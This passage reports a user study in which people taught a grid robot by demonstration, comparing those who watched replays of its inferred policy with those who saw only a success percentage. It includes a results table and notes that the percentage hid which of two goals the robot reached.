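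Each participant steered the robot to a goal five times. The system inferred a reward that explained those routes and calculated a policy from it. Half of the participants then watched five replays of the robot following its new policy from different starting points. The replays showed successes and failures in proportion to how often they occurred. The other participants saw only the percentage of starting points from which the robot succeeded. Everyone could then give more demonstrations, up to ten sets.

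Everyone who saw replays taught the robot to reach a goal from every starting point, but four people without replays never did. Replays also helped people teach the robot in fewer lessons and predict what it would do.

| Average correct predictions out of five | With replays | Without replays |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, after the first set of lessons | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next action, after the last set | 4.00 | 3.31 |
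| Goal reached, after the first set | 3.30 | 1.90 |
| Goal reached, after the last set | 4.80 | 3.90 |

The early predictions are better evidence than the later ones because, by the end, the robots of people who saw replays were more reliable, which would have made them easier to predict. A data error removed six people from the results for goals. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, even though one group made much better predictions.

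This robot had a learned policy but no neural network, and the participants weren't its developers. The explanations were just well-chosen recordings, which a developer with a simulator can make herself. One participant without replays kept teaching until the percentage stopped changing and then gave up, while another with replays noticed the robot was having trouble "from the other side".

The percentage also didn't show which goal the robot reached. The grid had a preferred goal and a less preferred one, and once a participant had demonstrated both, reaching either counted as success. A robot that always went to the less preferred goal could score 100 percent, and only someone who watched where it went would notice.
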